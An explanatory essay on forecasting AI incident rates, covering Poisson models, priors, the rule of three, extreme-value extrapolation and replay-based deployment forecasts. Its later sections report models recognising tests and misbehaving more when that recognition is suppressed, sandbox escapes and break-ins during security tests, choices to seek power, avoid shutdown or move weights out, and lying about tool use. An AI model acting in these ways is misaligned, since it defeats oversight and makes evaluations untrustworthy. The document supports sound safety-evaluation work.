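Measuring exposure in sessions instead of months raises the company's forecast probability of at least one incident next quarter from 39.3% to 52.8%. The company has had one incident per 10 million sessions, and it averaged 7.5 million sessions a quarter in the second year, so the expected count is 0.75 if the next quarter is equally busy. The 39.3% figure implies that use will fall back to its two-year average. It is still useful for comparing methods, since each can use either months or sessions.

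For cyberattacks, *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) proposes a longer chain of the same kind as future work. It would start with how often attackers exploit a software flaw, then estimate how often that leads to an attack on the organisation and how often such an attack causes a material loss. The resulting rate of material losses would go into the Poisson formula. The paper points out that an organisation could check the resulting probability against its own incident counts, but that this would take a long time. If the true probability for a quarter is 39.3%, about 61% of quarters will pass without an incident, so one such quarter is almost no evidence of whether the forecast was right.

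### Why a yearly probability can't be divided by twelve

For a full year, the company's expected count is 2 and the probability of at least one incident is 86.5%. For one month, the probability is 15.4%. Dividing the yearly probability by 12 gives only 7.2%, less than half the correct figure, because a year with four incidents adds no more to the yearly probability than a year with one.

Expected counts can be divided in this way, because they add up across months. To get from a yearly probability to a monthly one, a forecaster first has to recover the expected count:

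λt = −ln(1 − P) = −ln(1 − 0.865) = 2

Dividing 2 a year by 12 gives 1/6 a month, and the Poisson formula turns that into a 15.4% chance of at least one incident in a month. People also make the mistake in reverse, adding twelve monthly probabilities of 15.4% to get 184%, which is easy to spot as wrong because a probability can't exceed 100%.

Dividing a yearly probability by 12 is a good approximation when the event is rare. If the yearly probability is 2%, it gives 0.167% a month, and the exact method gives 0.168%. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, cite a requirement that critical aircraft systems suffer fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. They put the chance of at least one such failure at about 0.1 for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. The fleet would fly roughly 100 million hours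 in that time, so the expected count is 0.1 and the exact probability is 9.5%. Because a tiny hourly rate still gives the whole fleet a noticeable risk, a developer with millions of users should be equally careful about calling a failure rate per session negligible.

### How little four incidents reveal about the rate

So far we have treated the rate as exactly 1/6 a month, but that is only an estimate. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on risk analysis for the most advanced AI systems, also estimates the frequency of catastrophic events by dividing the number of events by the length of the record. It deliberately leaves slow changes in risk out of the model, and it stresses that decision-makers need a precise estimate as well as an unbiased one.

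A rate estimated from four events is imprecise. The standard deviation of a Poisson count is the square root of its expected value, so a system that averages four incidents in 24 months will often have two or six. The company can't tell from its record whether its count was typical, lucky or unlucky.

An exact 95% interval shows how wide the range is. Its upper end is the rate at which a record of four or fewer incidents would have only a 2.5% chance. That is an expected 10.24 incidents in 24 months, or 0.427 a month. Its lower end is the rate at which four or more would have only a 2.5% chance, an expected 1.09 incidents, or 0.045 a month. The Poisson formula converts these into probabilities for three months:

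| | Rate per month | Probability for three months |
|---|---|---|
| Lower end | 0.045 | 13% |
| Raw estimate | 0.167 | 39% |
| Upper end | 0.427 | 72% |

An insurer would charge very different prices at these probabilities, and the company's record is consistent with all of them. More data would narrow the range only slowly, and few AI products will exist in the same form for eight years. Even with 16 incidents over eight years, which is the same rate, the interval would run from 25% to 56%.

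The interval also accounts only for chance variation in the number of recorded incidents. It doesn't account for unreported incidents or a rate that varies from month to month, and it doesn't show which rates within the range are more likely. To get a single probability, the company has to weight the possible rates by how likely each one is.

### Weighting the possible rates with a prior

In Bayesian statistics, a forecaster starts with a prior, a set of weights for how plausible they consider each rate before seeing the record. They then use the record to update the prior to a posterior, giving more weight to rates that make the record likely and less to the others.

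For incident rates, the convenient choice of prior is a gamma distribution, which has two settings, a and b. It gives each rate λ a weight proportional to

λ^(a − 1) × e^(−bλ)

Under a Poisson process, the probability of seeing x incidents in T months is proportional to

λ^x × e^(−λT)

Multiplying the two gives the posterior:

λ^(a + x − 1) × e^(−(b + T)λ)

The posterior is another gamma distribution, with *a* + *x* in place of *a* and *b* + *T* in place of *b*. The prior therefore has the same effect as adding *a* imaginary incidents over *b* imaginary months to the real record. The average rate under the posterior is (*a* + *x*)/(*b* + *T*).

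To get a forecast, the company averages the chance of a quiet window, e^(−λt), over all the rates in the posterior. Littlewood and Strigini give the result:

P(no incident in t months) = ((b + T)/(b + T + t))^(a + x)

The company's record has x = 4 and T = 24, and the window is t = 3, but the company still has to choose a and b. Many forecasters want a prior that represents ignorance, so they add no imaginary time and set b to 0. They disagree about a. The scale-invariant prior, with a = 0, gives equal weight to each tenfold range of rates, so a rate between 0.01 and 0.1 a month is as plausible as one between 0.1 and 1. The flat prior, with a = 1, gives every rate the same weight. The Jeffreys prior, with a = 1/2, is a compromise between the two, and it gives the same forecast whether an analyst applies Jeffreys's method to the rate or to the average gap between incidents. *A time-invariant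 version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) reaches the same formula as the flat prior by another route, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, published it as a rule for forecasters.

| Prior | a | Probability for three months |
|---|---|---|
| Scale-invariant | 0 | 37.6% |
| Jeffreys | 1/2 | 41.1% |
| Flat, or Sevilla and Erdil's rule | 1 | 44.5% |

The scale-invariant prior gives an average rate of exactly 1/6 a month, yet its forecast is below the 39.3% that came from treating 1/6 as certain. Uncertainty about the rate lowers the probability of at least one incident, because that probability can't rise above 100% however high the rate is. Suppose the true rate is equally likely to be 1/12 or 1/4 a month, which average 1/6. The three-month probabilities are then 22.1% and 52.8%, which average 37.4%, less than 39.3%.

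With four incidents on record, the choice between these priors changes the forecast by seven percentage points. This is small compared with an interval from 13% to 72%, so the company should not spend long choosing. The choice matters far more when there are no incidents on record.

### The rule of three

Now suppose the assistant had gone 24 months without a serious incident. The raw rate is zero, so the Poisson formula gives a zero chance of an incident in any future period. That conclusion isn't justified, because a system that averages one incident every five years would also get through most two-year periods without one.

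A common remedy is to ask how high the rate could be before such a quiet record became surprising. If "surprising" means a chance below 5%, the highest rate that escapes it satisfies

e^(−λT) = 0.05

which gives λ = 2.996/T, or about 3/T. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 24 quiet months, the upper bound is 3/24 = 0.125 incidents a month, and the chance of at least one incident in the next three months is at most about 31%.

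*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. After n operations without it, the upper bound on the risk per operation is 3/n, provided n is above 30. After 100 operations, the complication could still affect up to 3% of patients. When n is smaller than 30, 3/n is too high. For 10 operations it gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%.

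The rule helps rebut the claim that something can't happen because it never has. But it gives the upper end of a range, which people often use as an estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, describe a case in which this would have misled the parents of a newborn. Smith's daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The disorder affects about one baby in 250,000. To work out whether she had it, her parents needed to know how often the test gives a false positive, but it had not yet given one.

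The rule of three puts the rate of false alarms at up to 3 in 13,000. At that rate, the chance that the baby really had the disorder is just under 2%. At a rate of zero, it would be 100%. Winkler and colleagues instead combined the record with expert opinion about the test. They estimated one false alarm per 14,000 babies, which gave a 5.3% chance that the baby had the disorder. The seemingly cautious upper bound therefore made the disorder look about a third as likely as their best estimate did.

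The same thing can happen with alarms about AI misuse. If a monitoring system has never raised a false alarm, an analyst who assumes the highest plausible false-alarm rate will be too quick to dismiss the first real alarm.

Combining several upper bounds also compounds their pessimism beyond the intended 5% level, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns. Suppose the company tracks four types of serious incident and has seen none of any type in 24 months. The bound for each is 0.125 a month, and adding the four gives 0.5 a month, or a 78% chance of some incident in the next three months. Applying the rule to the four types together gives the original bound of 31%, because the company has also gone 24 months without an incident of any type. The higher figure comes from splitting the same record into categories and adding their bounds, not from any evidence that the assistant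 is more dangerous.

### Laplace's rule and the choice of time unit

A forecaster who wants a best estimate instead of an upper bound often uses Laplace's rule of succession. It applies to repeated trials, each of which either produces the event or doesn't. After S events in N trials, the probability of an event in the next trial is

(S + 1)/(N + 2)

The rule follows from a prior under which every probability between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. This is equivalent to adding one trial with an event and one without to the observed data, so the estimate is never exactly zero.

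For a surgeon, each operation is a trial. For a company counting incidents over time, there is no natural trial, and the choice of unit changes the answer. Two quiet years are two trials without an event, so the chance of an incident in the third year is 1/4, or 25%. But they are also 24 quiet months. After N quiet trials, the chance that the next m are also quiet is

(N + 1)/(N + m + 1)

After 24 months without an incident, the chance of getting through the next 12 without one is 25/37, so the chance of an incident is 32.4%. This is about seven percentage points higher than the previous forecast, even though the record and the window are the same.

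Sevilla and Erdil trace the discrepancy to the prior. A forecaster who counts in years starts by giving each year a 50% chance of being quiet. One who counts in months gives each month a 50% chance, and the chance that 12 months in a row are quiet is then only 1 in 13. It is not 1 in 4,096, as it would be for 12 coin tosses, because each quiet month makes the next one more likely to be quiet too. The two forecasters therefore disagree before they have seen any data:

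| Unit of time | Chance of a quiet first year, before any data | Chance of an incident in the next year, after two quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 50% | 25.0% |
| Months | 7.7% | 32.4% |
| Days | 0.3% | 33.3% |

Applying the rule to days instead of years builds in the assumption that an incident in the first year is almost certain, though nobody chooses days for that reason.

### A rule that does not depend on the unit

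Sevilla and Erdil remove the problem by replacing trials with a Poisson process in continuous time and looking for a prior that is the same in every unit. Suppose f(λ) is the weight that the prior gives to each rate. If the forecaster changes units, every rate is multiplied by a constant c. The weights stay the same only if

c × f(cλ) = f(λ)

for every c and every λ, and the only function that satisfies this is proportional to 1/λ. This is the scale-invariant prior, with a = 0 and b = 0. After S incidents in a period of length T, the chance of no incident in the next t is then

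(1 + t/T)^(−S)

Only the ratio t/T appears, so it makes no difference whether the forecaster measures both in days or in years.

The formula breaks down when S = 0, because it gives a 100% chance of no incident. The scale-invariant prior has an infinite amount of weight on rates close to zero, and a quiet record does nothing to remove it. Sevilla and Erdil turn to Laplace's rule for this case and cut time into ever finer slices. The chance of a quiet window, (N + 1)/(N + m + 1), then approaches

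1/(1 + t/T)

They get the same result from a simple version of Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction that gives more weight to patterns a short computer program could produce. Littlewood and Strigini found it in 1993 using a flat prior on the rate. After 24 months without an incident, the chance of one in the next three months is 3/(24 + 3), or 11.1%.

That leaves an inconsistency, since the formula for one incident is also 1/(1 + t/T). A company with one incident in two years would get the same forecast as a company with none. Sevilla and Erdil therefore add one virtual event to every count, including counts above zero:

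| How the forecaster chose the observation period | Chance of no incident in the next t |
|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | (1 + t/T)^(−(S + 1)) |
| Starts at the first known incident | (1 + t/T)^(−S) |

The second form is for records that begin with an incident. If an outside analyst starts the observation period at the first incident in the news, the record is certain to include that incident, so its presence provides no evidence about the rate. The analyst subtracts it and adds the virtual event, which brings the count back to S.

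In the worked example, the company knows when it launched the assistant, so its observation period is fixed and the first form gives a 44.5% chance of an incident in the next three months. An outsider who knows only about the incidents in months 6, 14, 19 and 23 would start counting in month 6, which gives four incidents in about 18 months. The second form then gives 46.0%. If the outsider used the first form by mistake, the forecast would be 53.7%.

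Sevilla and Erdil illustrate their method with earthquakes in Chile of magnitude 8 or more. Three had occurred in the 12 years before the summer of 2022, counting from the first of them. From this record, they calculate a 62.2% chance of another in the next 7.5 years. They leave out the virtual event that they recommend elsewhere in the article, and including it raises the chance to 76.7%. With a longer record of 14 earthquakes since 1906, the virtual event makes much less difference, raising the chance from 55.6% to 58.2%. A forecaster with only a few incidents should calculate the chance both with and without the virtual event.

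### Does the virtual event make the forecast too high?

For an incident that has never happened, the virtual event is the only event in the forecast, so the choice of prior matters a great deal. After 24 months without an incident, the company would estimate the chance of one in the next three months at 11.1% with the flat prior and 5.7% with the Jeffreys prior, which in effect adds half an event. The scale-invariant prior adds none and gives no usable answer. Winkler and colleagues found the same sensitivity to the prior in medical trials. After 10 patients without a reaction, priors that statisticians regard as uninformative gave upper bounds on the risk ranging from almost zero to 23.8%.

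Critics of Laplace's rule object that it overstates the chance of unprecedented events, and the time-invariant version has the same fault. One month after a launch with no incidents, it gives a 75% chance of a serious incident in the next three months. After only one day without incidents, it gives about 99%. No developer would release a product it believed to be that dangerous, and most products do not have a serious incident in their first three months. The estimates are too high because adding a virtual event to such a short record amounts to assuming a very high rate. Sevilla and Erdil acknowledge this problem. They call forecasts with the virtual event "aggressive" and advise against using the rule when the forecast period is much longer than the period observed. Littlewood and Strigini used the equivalent flat prior and called that prior "rather unrealistic".

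Their answer is to use an informative prior, one that draws on knowledge from outside the record. Sevilla and Erdil point to a method by the researcher Tom Davidson, who keeps one virtual event but sets the probability for the first year by looking at comparable cases. Suppose one in ten comparable assistants had a serious incident in its first year. In the gamma formula, a = 1 and b has to satisfy

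12/(b + 12) = 0.1

so b = 108 months. After 24 quiet months, the chance of an incident in the next three is

3/(108 + 24 + 3) = 2.2%

This is a fifth of the 11.1% that the time-invariant rule gives. Most of the reduction comes from the comparison with other assistants, since the same prior would have given 2.7% before launch. If half of the comparable assistants had had an incident in their first year, b would be 12 and the forecast would be 7.7%. The company therefore has to defend its choice of comparable products, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are. A developer that wants to launch also has an incentive to compare its product with the safest ones it can find.

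The shape of the prior matters, not only its average. Winkler and colleagues consider a new contrast agent, a substance that makes tissue easier to see on a scan. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and 167 patients have had the new one without a reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's risk, which seems far too pessimistic for a similar drug. Winkler and colleagues instead use a prior with an average risk of 0.15% and 95% confidence that the risk is below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, their estimate falls to 0.022%.

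This fall looks too steep. If the new agent were as risky as the old one, there would still be a 78% chance of seeing no reaction in 167 patients, so the trial is weak evidence that the new agent is safer. Their prior put most of its weight on risks very close to zero, so even this weak evidence was enough to rule out much of the rest. A prior with the same average but one full virtual reaction would have given an estimate of 0.12%. Winkler and colleagues show that priors with the same average can lead to very different results when no events have been observed, and they recommend reporting the whole range of plausible risks instead of one cautious bound.

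Informative priors are still the better choice where there is real knowledge to put into them, because the alternative ignores what engineers have learned from months of testing the product. The time-invariant rule is most useful as a quick check, or where the comparable cases are too poor for people to agree on them. The two approaches give similar answers once the real record is much longer than the imaginary time in the prior, but with b = 108 months that would take decades. A company that publishes a forecast based on a short record with few or no incidents should also publish the prior it used and the forecast that another reasonable prior would give.

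### Why the estimate falls during a quiet period

Under the time-invariant rule, the chance of an incident in the next three months is 20% after 12 months without one, 11.1% after 24 and 7.7% after 36. The estimate keeps falling even though the Poisson model assumes that the true rate never changes.

The estimated incident rate falls because the forecaster has learned more, while the assistant remains as dangerous as it was at launch. At launch, its rate could have been one incident a month or one a decade. A rate of one a month would almost certainly have produced an incident within two years, so two years without one nearly rules it out, while a rate of one a decade remains plausible. The average over the remaining possible rates is therefore lower.

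This affects forecasts for long windows. After 24 quiet months, the average rate under the rule is 1/24 a month. Putting that number into the Poisson formula gives a 63.2% chance of an incident in the next 24 months, but the rule gives 50%. The Poisson calculation treats 1/24 as the known rate. The rule allows for the true rate being much lower, in which case the next two years will probably be quiet too.

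The same thing happens after incidents. If the company in the worked example gets through the next three months without one, it will have had four incidents in 27 months, and its forecast for the following three months will fall from 44.5% to 41.0%. A fifth incident during those next three months would instead raise the forecast to 46.9%. Neither change would be evidence that the assistant had become safer or more dangerous, because the forecast is calculated on the assumption that the underlying incident rate is constant.

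## Forecasting failures too rare to appear in testing

The company with the AI assistant can learn from 24 months of real use, but the developer of an unreleased model has only its tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) put typical test sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, while released models process billions a day.

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 test queries and sees no failures. By the rule of three, at 95% confidence, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300,000 failures in a billion queries. A model that fails once in 100 million queries would almost certainly pass the same test, yet it would produce about 10 failures in a billion queries. To show with 95% confidence that a billion queries would produce at most one failure on average, the developer would need to run three billion test queries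 without a failure.

The assistant in the worked example has had one serious incident per 10 million sessions. If the company had tested 10,000 typical sessions before launch, it would have had a 0.1% chance of seeing one.

As with incident counts, the result depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses 9,000 answers per model to 90 prompts. The gap between models' failure rates depended on whether the researchers counted gibberish and answers that merely failed to refuse as failures.

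### The elicitation probability of a query

Most tests take one answer per query and record a pass or a fail. Jones and colleagues instead sample many answers to each query to estimate its elicitation probability, which they define as the probability that a randomly sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. If a model refuses a dangerous request 99 times out of 100 and complies once, the estimated elicitation probability is 0.01, but a test with one answer would probably record that query as safe.

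A few queries often account for most of the risk. Suppose 999 queries each have an elicitation probability of one in a million, and one more has a probability of 0.1. That one query accounts for 99% of the expected failures. A larger deployment will include rarer and more dangerous queries, so the developer needs to know how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries.

Jones and colleagues define Q(n) as the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches or exceeds, which is roughly the highest value to expect among n queries. A developer with 1,000 test queries can measure Q(100) directly but has to extrapolate to estimate Q(100,000).

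### Extrapolating from the highest values

The extrapolation relies on extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution comes to resemble one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, and proceed as follows:

1. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). The score rises with p and spreads out very small probabilities so that they are easier to compare.
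2. They take the ten highest scores in the test. For each, they note the fraction S of queries that score higher.
3. They fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where a is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores.
4. They set S to 1/n and solve for the score that one query in n exceeds, which gives ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a.
5. They convert that score back into a probability, Q(n) = e^(−e^(−ψ(n))).

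The result is a power law. Each time n grows tenfold, −log Q(n) shrinks by the same factor. In an invented example, a developer tests 1,000 queries and finds that one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6, and one in 1,000 at least 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds, and the method assumes that it will keep shrinking at that pace:

| One query in | Exponent | Elicitation probability |
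|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | −4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.78 | 1.7% |

With one answer per query, this test would almost certainly have found no failures. Yet the forecast is that, among 100,000 queries, the one most likely to cause a failure will do so about once in 60 attempts.

From the same fitted tail, the researchers forecast the fraction of queries above a chosen threshold. They also forecast the probability of at least one failure when the model answers each of n queries once:

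1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The chance of at least one failure can be high even when every query looks safe. If 10,000 queries each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a failure, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested forecasts of misuse by having an AI model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They gave the queries to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. In most of these experiments they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which takes much less compute than sampling full answers.

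They also studied misaligned actions: seeking power, avoiding shutdown, and moving the model's own weights or other important information to outside systems. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions under 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. A model's answers to such questions may be a poor guide to what it does when it can act.

Their baseline was a log-normal method, which fits a curve to all the test queries instead of only the ten most dangerous. The table converts their average errors into the factor by which a typical forecast missed:

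| Forecast | Extreme-value method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability for misuse | 50 | 250 |
| Fraction of misuse queries above a threshold, from 1,000 test queries | 6 | 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 test queries | 20 | 320 |
| Fraction of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 11 | 12,600 |

The extreme-value method is clearly better, but its average error, a factor of 50, is still large. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of their forecasts of the highest probability came within a factor of ten. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average error, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Most of these probabilities were tiny, so the absolute errors averaged less than 0.02. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Underestimates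 matter because they give developers false confidence.

The researchers' forecasts were more accurate in a smaller experiment that sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. A typical forecast of the highest elicitation probability was off by a factor of 1.5, and the researchers correctly predicted 75% of the time whether that probability would exceed one half.

Jones and colleagues claim their forecasts are accurate across up to three orders of magnitude of query volume, for example from 100 queries to 100,000. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion in use spans six orders of magnitude. They expect the method to extend that far, but generating enough queries to check would be prohibitively expensive. Small measurement errors also grow as the forecast extends further. If the developer in the invented example had measured 0.003% instead of 0.01% for one query in 1,000, the forecast for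 one in 100,000 would fall from 1.7% to 0.3%.

### When test queries differ from real ones

These experiments drew the test queries and the "deployment" queries from the same source. A developer can approximate this match by testing on past conversations or running a small beta test. But Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when deployment queries start to differ from the test queries, and their simulated attackers did not learn from failure.

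An attacker who finds a query with a 1.7% chance of success can send it 100 times and have an 81% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. If the attacker then posts it on a forum, a query that was one in 100,000 becomes common. The developer's fitted tail describes queries written before anyone knew which ones worked, so it can greatly understate the danger from a determined group.

Ordinary users' requests also change over time. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) lists new applications, world events, new third-party tools and seasonal habits among the reasons past conversations may not resemble future ones. A model that can operate a browser will receive requests that no one would have sent to a predecessor that couldn't.

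### When models recognise tests

A forecast from testing also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests and in use. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 records of its own earlier work and asked it to identify which came from evaluations. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from every group of traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Recognising a test need not change a model's behaviour, but GPT-5.2 also reasoned about how it was being overseen in 62% to 76% of alignment tests, compared with 0.12% of real conversations.

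Anthropic tried to measure how recognising a test affects Claude Opus 4.6's behaviour by suppressing the internal representations the model uses to recognise tests. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes the company's finding that this modestly increased some misbehaviour, especially cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. The tests may therefore have understated how readily the model would help a real attacker. Alternatively, suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case the suspicion would also protect real users. Anthropic's August risk report lists as a limitation of its assessment that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

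Test recognition could also make a test overstate the risk. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines the break-ins by Claude models, which all happened during security tests. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. A model that treats its environment as simulated may do things it would avoid when working for a customer. A forecaster can't apply a standard correction for test recognition, because even the direction of the bias is uncertain.

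### Comparing forecasts with rates after release

Williams and colleagues replay real conversations, which removes most of the signs a model could use to recognize a test. They take a sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the unreleased model write the next response. An AI grader then counts the failures. After release, they run the same grader on the new model's real conversations and compare the two rates.

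They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four models between August 2025 and March 2026. Across 60 comparisons covering GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts fell within a factor of two to five. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 responses:

| Failure | Predicted | Observed | Previous model |
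|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
| Extremist content | 1.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| Fabricating facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |

The forecast predicted the tripling in lies about tools, which a developer relying on the previous model's rate would have missed. But it was wrong by a factor of 21 on calculator hacking, where the model uses its browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay system and the real product. They estimate that with a perfect replica of the product, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

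The replay forecast was closer than an assumption of no change for 11 of the 20 kinds of failure, but it was no better on average. It was more useful where rates had changed by at least half, where it was closer in 8 of 11 cases. Developers most need a warning about these large changes, though no one knows in advance which rates will change.

The comparison was also less strict than a test of predictions fixed before launch. The researchers registered predictions before GPT-5.4 came out, but after its release they improved their method and registered new predictions before looking at the results. The same AI grader produced both the predicted and the observed rates, so if it misses a type of failure, both rates can be too low and still agree.

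An outside auditor can use the method without a company's private logs. Williams and colleagues repeated it with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the estimates were still accurate enough to separate common failures from uncommon ones.

Replaying conversations also requires a very large sample to find rare failures. Williams and colleagues designed their search for new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 to detect those that occur in at least about 1 in 35,000 responses. A failure just below that rate could happen about 28,000 times in a billion responses. If the company in the worked example replayed a million sessions, it would have only a 10% chance of including one like those that led to its serious incidents. For a 95% chance, it would need to replay 30 million, as many as it handled in the second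 year.

Neither study used real-world data to check forecasts of failures too rare to appear in testing. Williams and colleagues checked forecasts against real use, but only for failures common enough to count. Jones and colleagues did forecast failures absent from their tests, using only additional machine-written queries to check the results. To narrow this gap, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the risky conversations and then correcting for the oversampling.

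### Why an adversarial test rate is not a deployment rate

That correction is essential, because failure rates on prompts chosen to cause trouble are far higher than in ordinary use. OpenAI tests its models on "challenging prompts", real messages that made earlier models fail. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues give the failure rates on these prompts and in real conversations:

| Failure | Challenging prompts | Real use | Ratio |
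|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 0.014% | 1,200 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 0.063% | 330 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 0.110% | 60 |
| Extremist content | 0.0% | 0.005% | None |

A forecaster can't estimate the rate in real use by dividing the test rate by a standard number, since the ratio between them varies twentyfold even among the three categories that have one. The two rates can also move in opposite directions. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rate of help with violent wrongdoing rose from 2.1% to 2.9% on the challenging prompts but fell by about a third in real use.

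Tests of whether AI agents stay inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach, need the same care. O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, report that recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of deliberately tempting scenarios. Applying a fifth to a billion ordinary agent runs would predict 200 million escapes, which makes no sense because few ordinary runs offer the same temptation. The rate in use depends on how often such a situation arises:

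rate in use = share of runs with such a situation × failure rate in that situation

An adversarial test estimates only the failure rate in the situation it presents. If that rate is 20% and one run in a million presents the situation, a billion runs would produce 200 failures. If one run in 10,000 presents it, they would produce 20,000. The developer has to look at real use to find how often the situation arises, and then allow for any safeguards that were absent from the test.

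The estimated rate of Anthropic's break-ins depends heavily on the denominator. In July 2026 the company reported three incidents involving six of 141,006 evaluation runs, or about one run in 23,500, according to a post quoted by Willison (2026). After finding a fourth incident, Anthropic searched some 481 million records and found no others as severe. Four incidents in that many records is about one per 120 million. Many of the records came from work unrelated to security, and all four incidents came from tests built by the same outside partner. Neither figure measures how often such incidents happen to customers. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where no one has told the model to carry out a cyberattack and the usual safeguards are running, but it infers this from the circumstances of the incidents, not from a measured rate.

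Test rates are better suited to comparing models than to forecasting how often incidents will happen in real use. Punto Informatico's *Claude Opus 5.5 non attaccherà nessuna azienda* reports that in about 2,000 scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to get around its instructions 85% less often than Opus 5. The article concludes that the new model is very unlikely to escape and attack real companies. But even the comparison between models depends on the choice of test. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model got the best score so far on the company's main alignment tests. In the agent tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), however, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared. Those tests ran without the additional production safeguards. Customers would see the same 85% reduction only if their work presented the same mix of situations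 as the scenarios. Even then, a forecaster would need to know how often Opus 5 got around its instructions in real use to calculate a rate for Opus 5.5.

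## Testing whether the incident rate is stable

The company's estimate of a 39.3% chance of a serious incident in the next three months assumes that the assistant was as likely to cause one in month 1 as in month 24. Three of the four incidents happened in the second year. That could be a coincidence, or the rate could be rising, in which case the two-year average understates the current rate.

### The case for assuming a stable rate

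A forecast from a stable rate needs only one count and one denominator, so anyone who doubts it can redo the division. A forecast with a trend also requires choosing a starting date, the shape of the curve and how far to extend it. People who want to loosen the classifier and people who want to keep it can both make these choices to favor their position.

A handful of incidents is also too few to estimate a trend reliably. Suppose the company's rate has changed by a constant percentage each month. The best fit to incidents in months 6, 14, 19 and 23 is a rate that doubles about every nine months, but a rough 95% interval runs from halving every nine months to doubling every three. With a trend, the forecaster has to estimate two numbers instead of one, and each is less certain than the single constant rate. Minitab's *What is a trend test?*, a help page for a statistics program, advises users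 who find no significant trend to keep the constant-rate model because it is simpler.

Researchers sometimes assume constant rates even when the data they report show growth. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) reports that the number of incidents and hazards in the OECD's monitor rose from about 20 a month in 2018 to over 500 by late 2023. Yet in the paper's simulation of a regulator's workload, reports arrive independently at constant rates of 25 a month from the public, 12 from organised testing and 5 from experts. Constant rates are reasonable for comparing methods of sorting the queue of reports, but they would forecast its length poorly.

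The best argument for stability is about the rate of incidents per use. Abraham and colleagues argue that when self-driving cars keep to an unchanged area of operation, their developers have every reason not to make them more dangerous, so the number of incidents depends mainly on miles driven. They interpret California's incident record as a series of changes in deployment. Waymo's first recorded incident came in February 2016, Cruise's arrival appeared in the record in June 2022, and Cruise left after an accident in October 2023. The company in the worked example can make a similar argument, since it had one incident per 10 million sessions in both years.

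But a developer's incentives only make a rising rate unlikely, and the rate could still fall. The researchers fitted a decline to California's rate per mile that would roughly halve it over four years, but with only 39 incidents the decline wasn't statistically significant. The argument from incentives is also much weaker for misuse, because attackers benefit when their attacks succeed more often.

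### What makes the rate change

Some causes change the average rate, and others mainly make incidents arrive together:

| Cause | Usual effect on the rate | Does it cause clusters? |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Raises it for some failures and lowers it for others | Yes, if many users switch at once |
| New tools and permissions | Raises it, and makes new kinds of incident possible | Sometimes |
| Misusers who learn | Raises it until someone responds | Yes, when a method spreads |
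| Fixes and safeguards | Lowers it | No |
| Shared flaws and triggers | May leave the long-run average unchanged | Yes |

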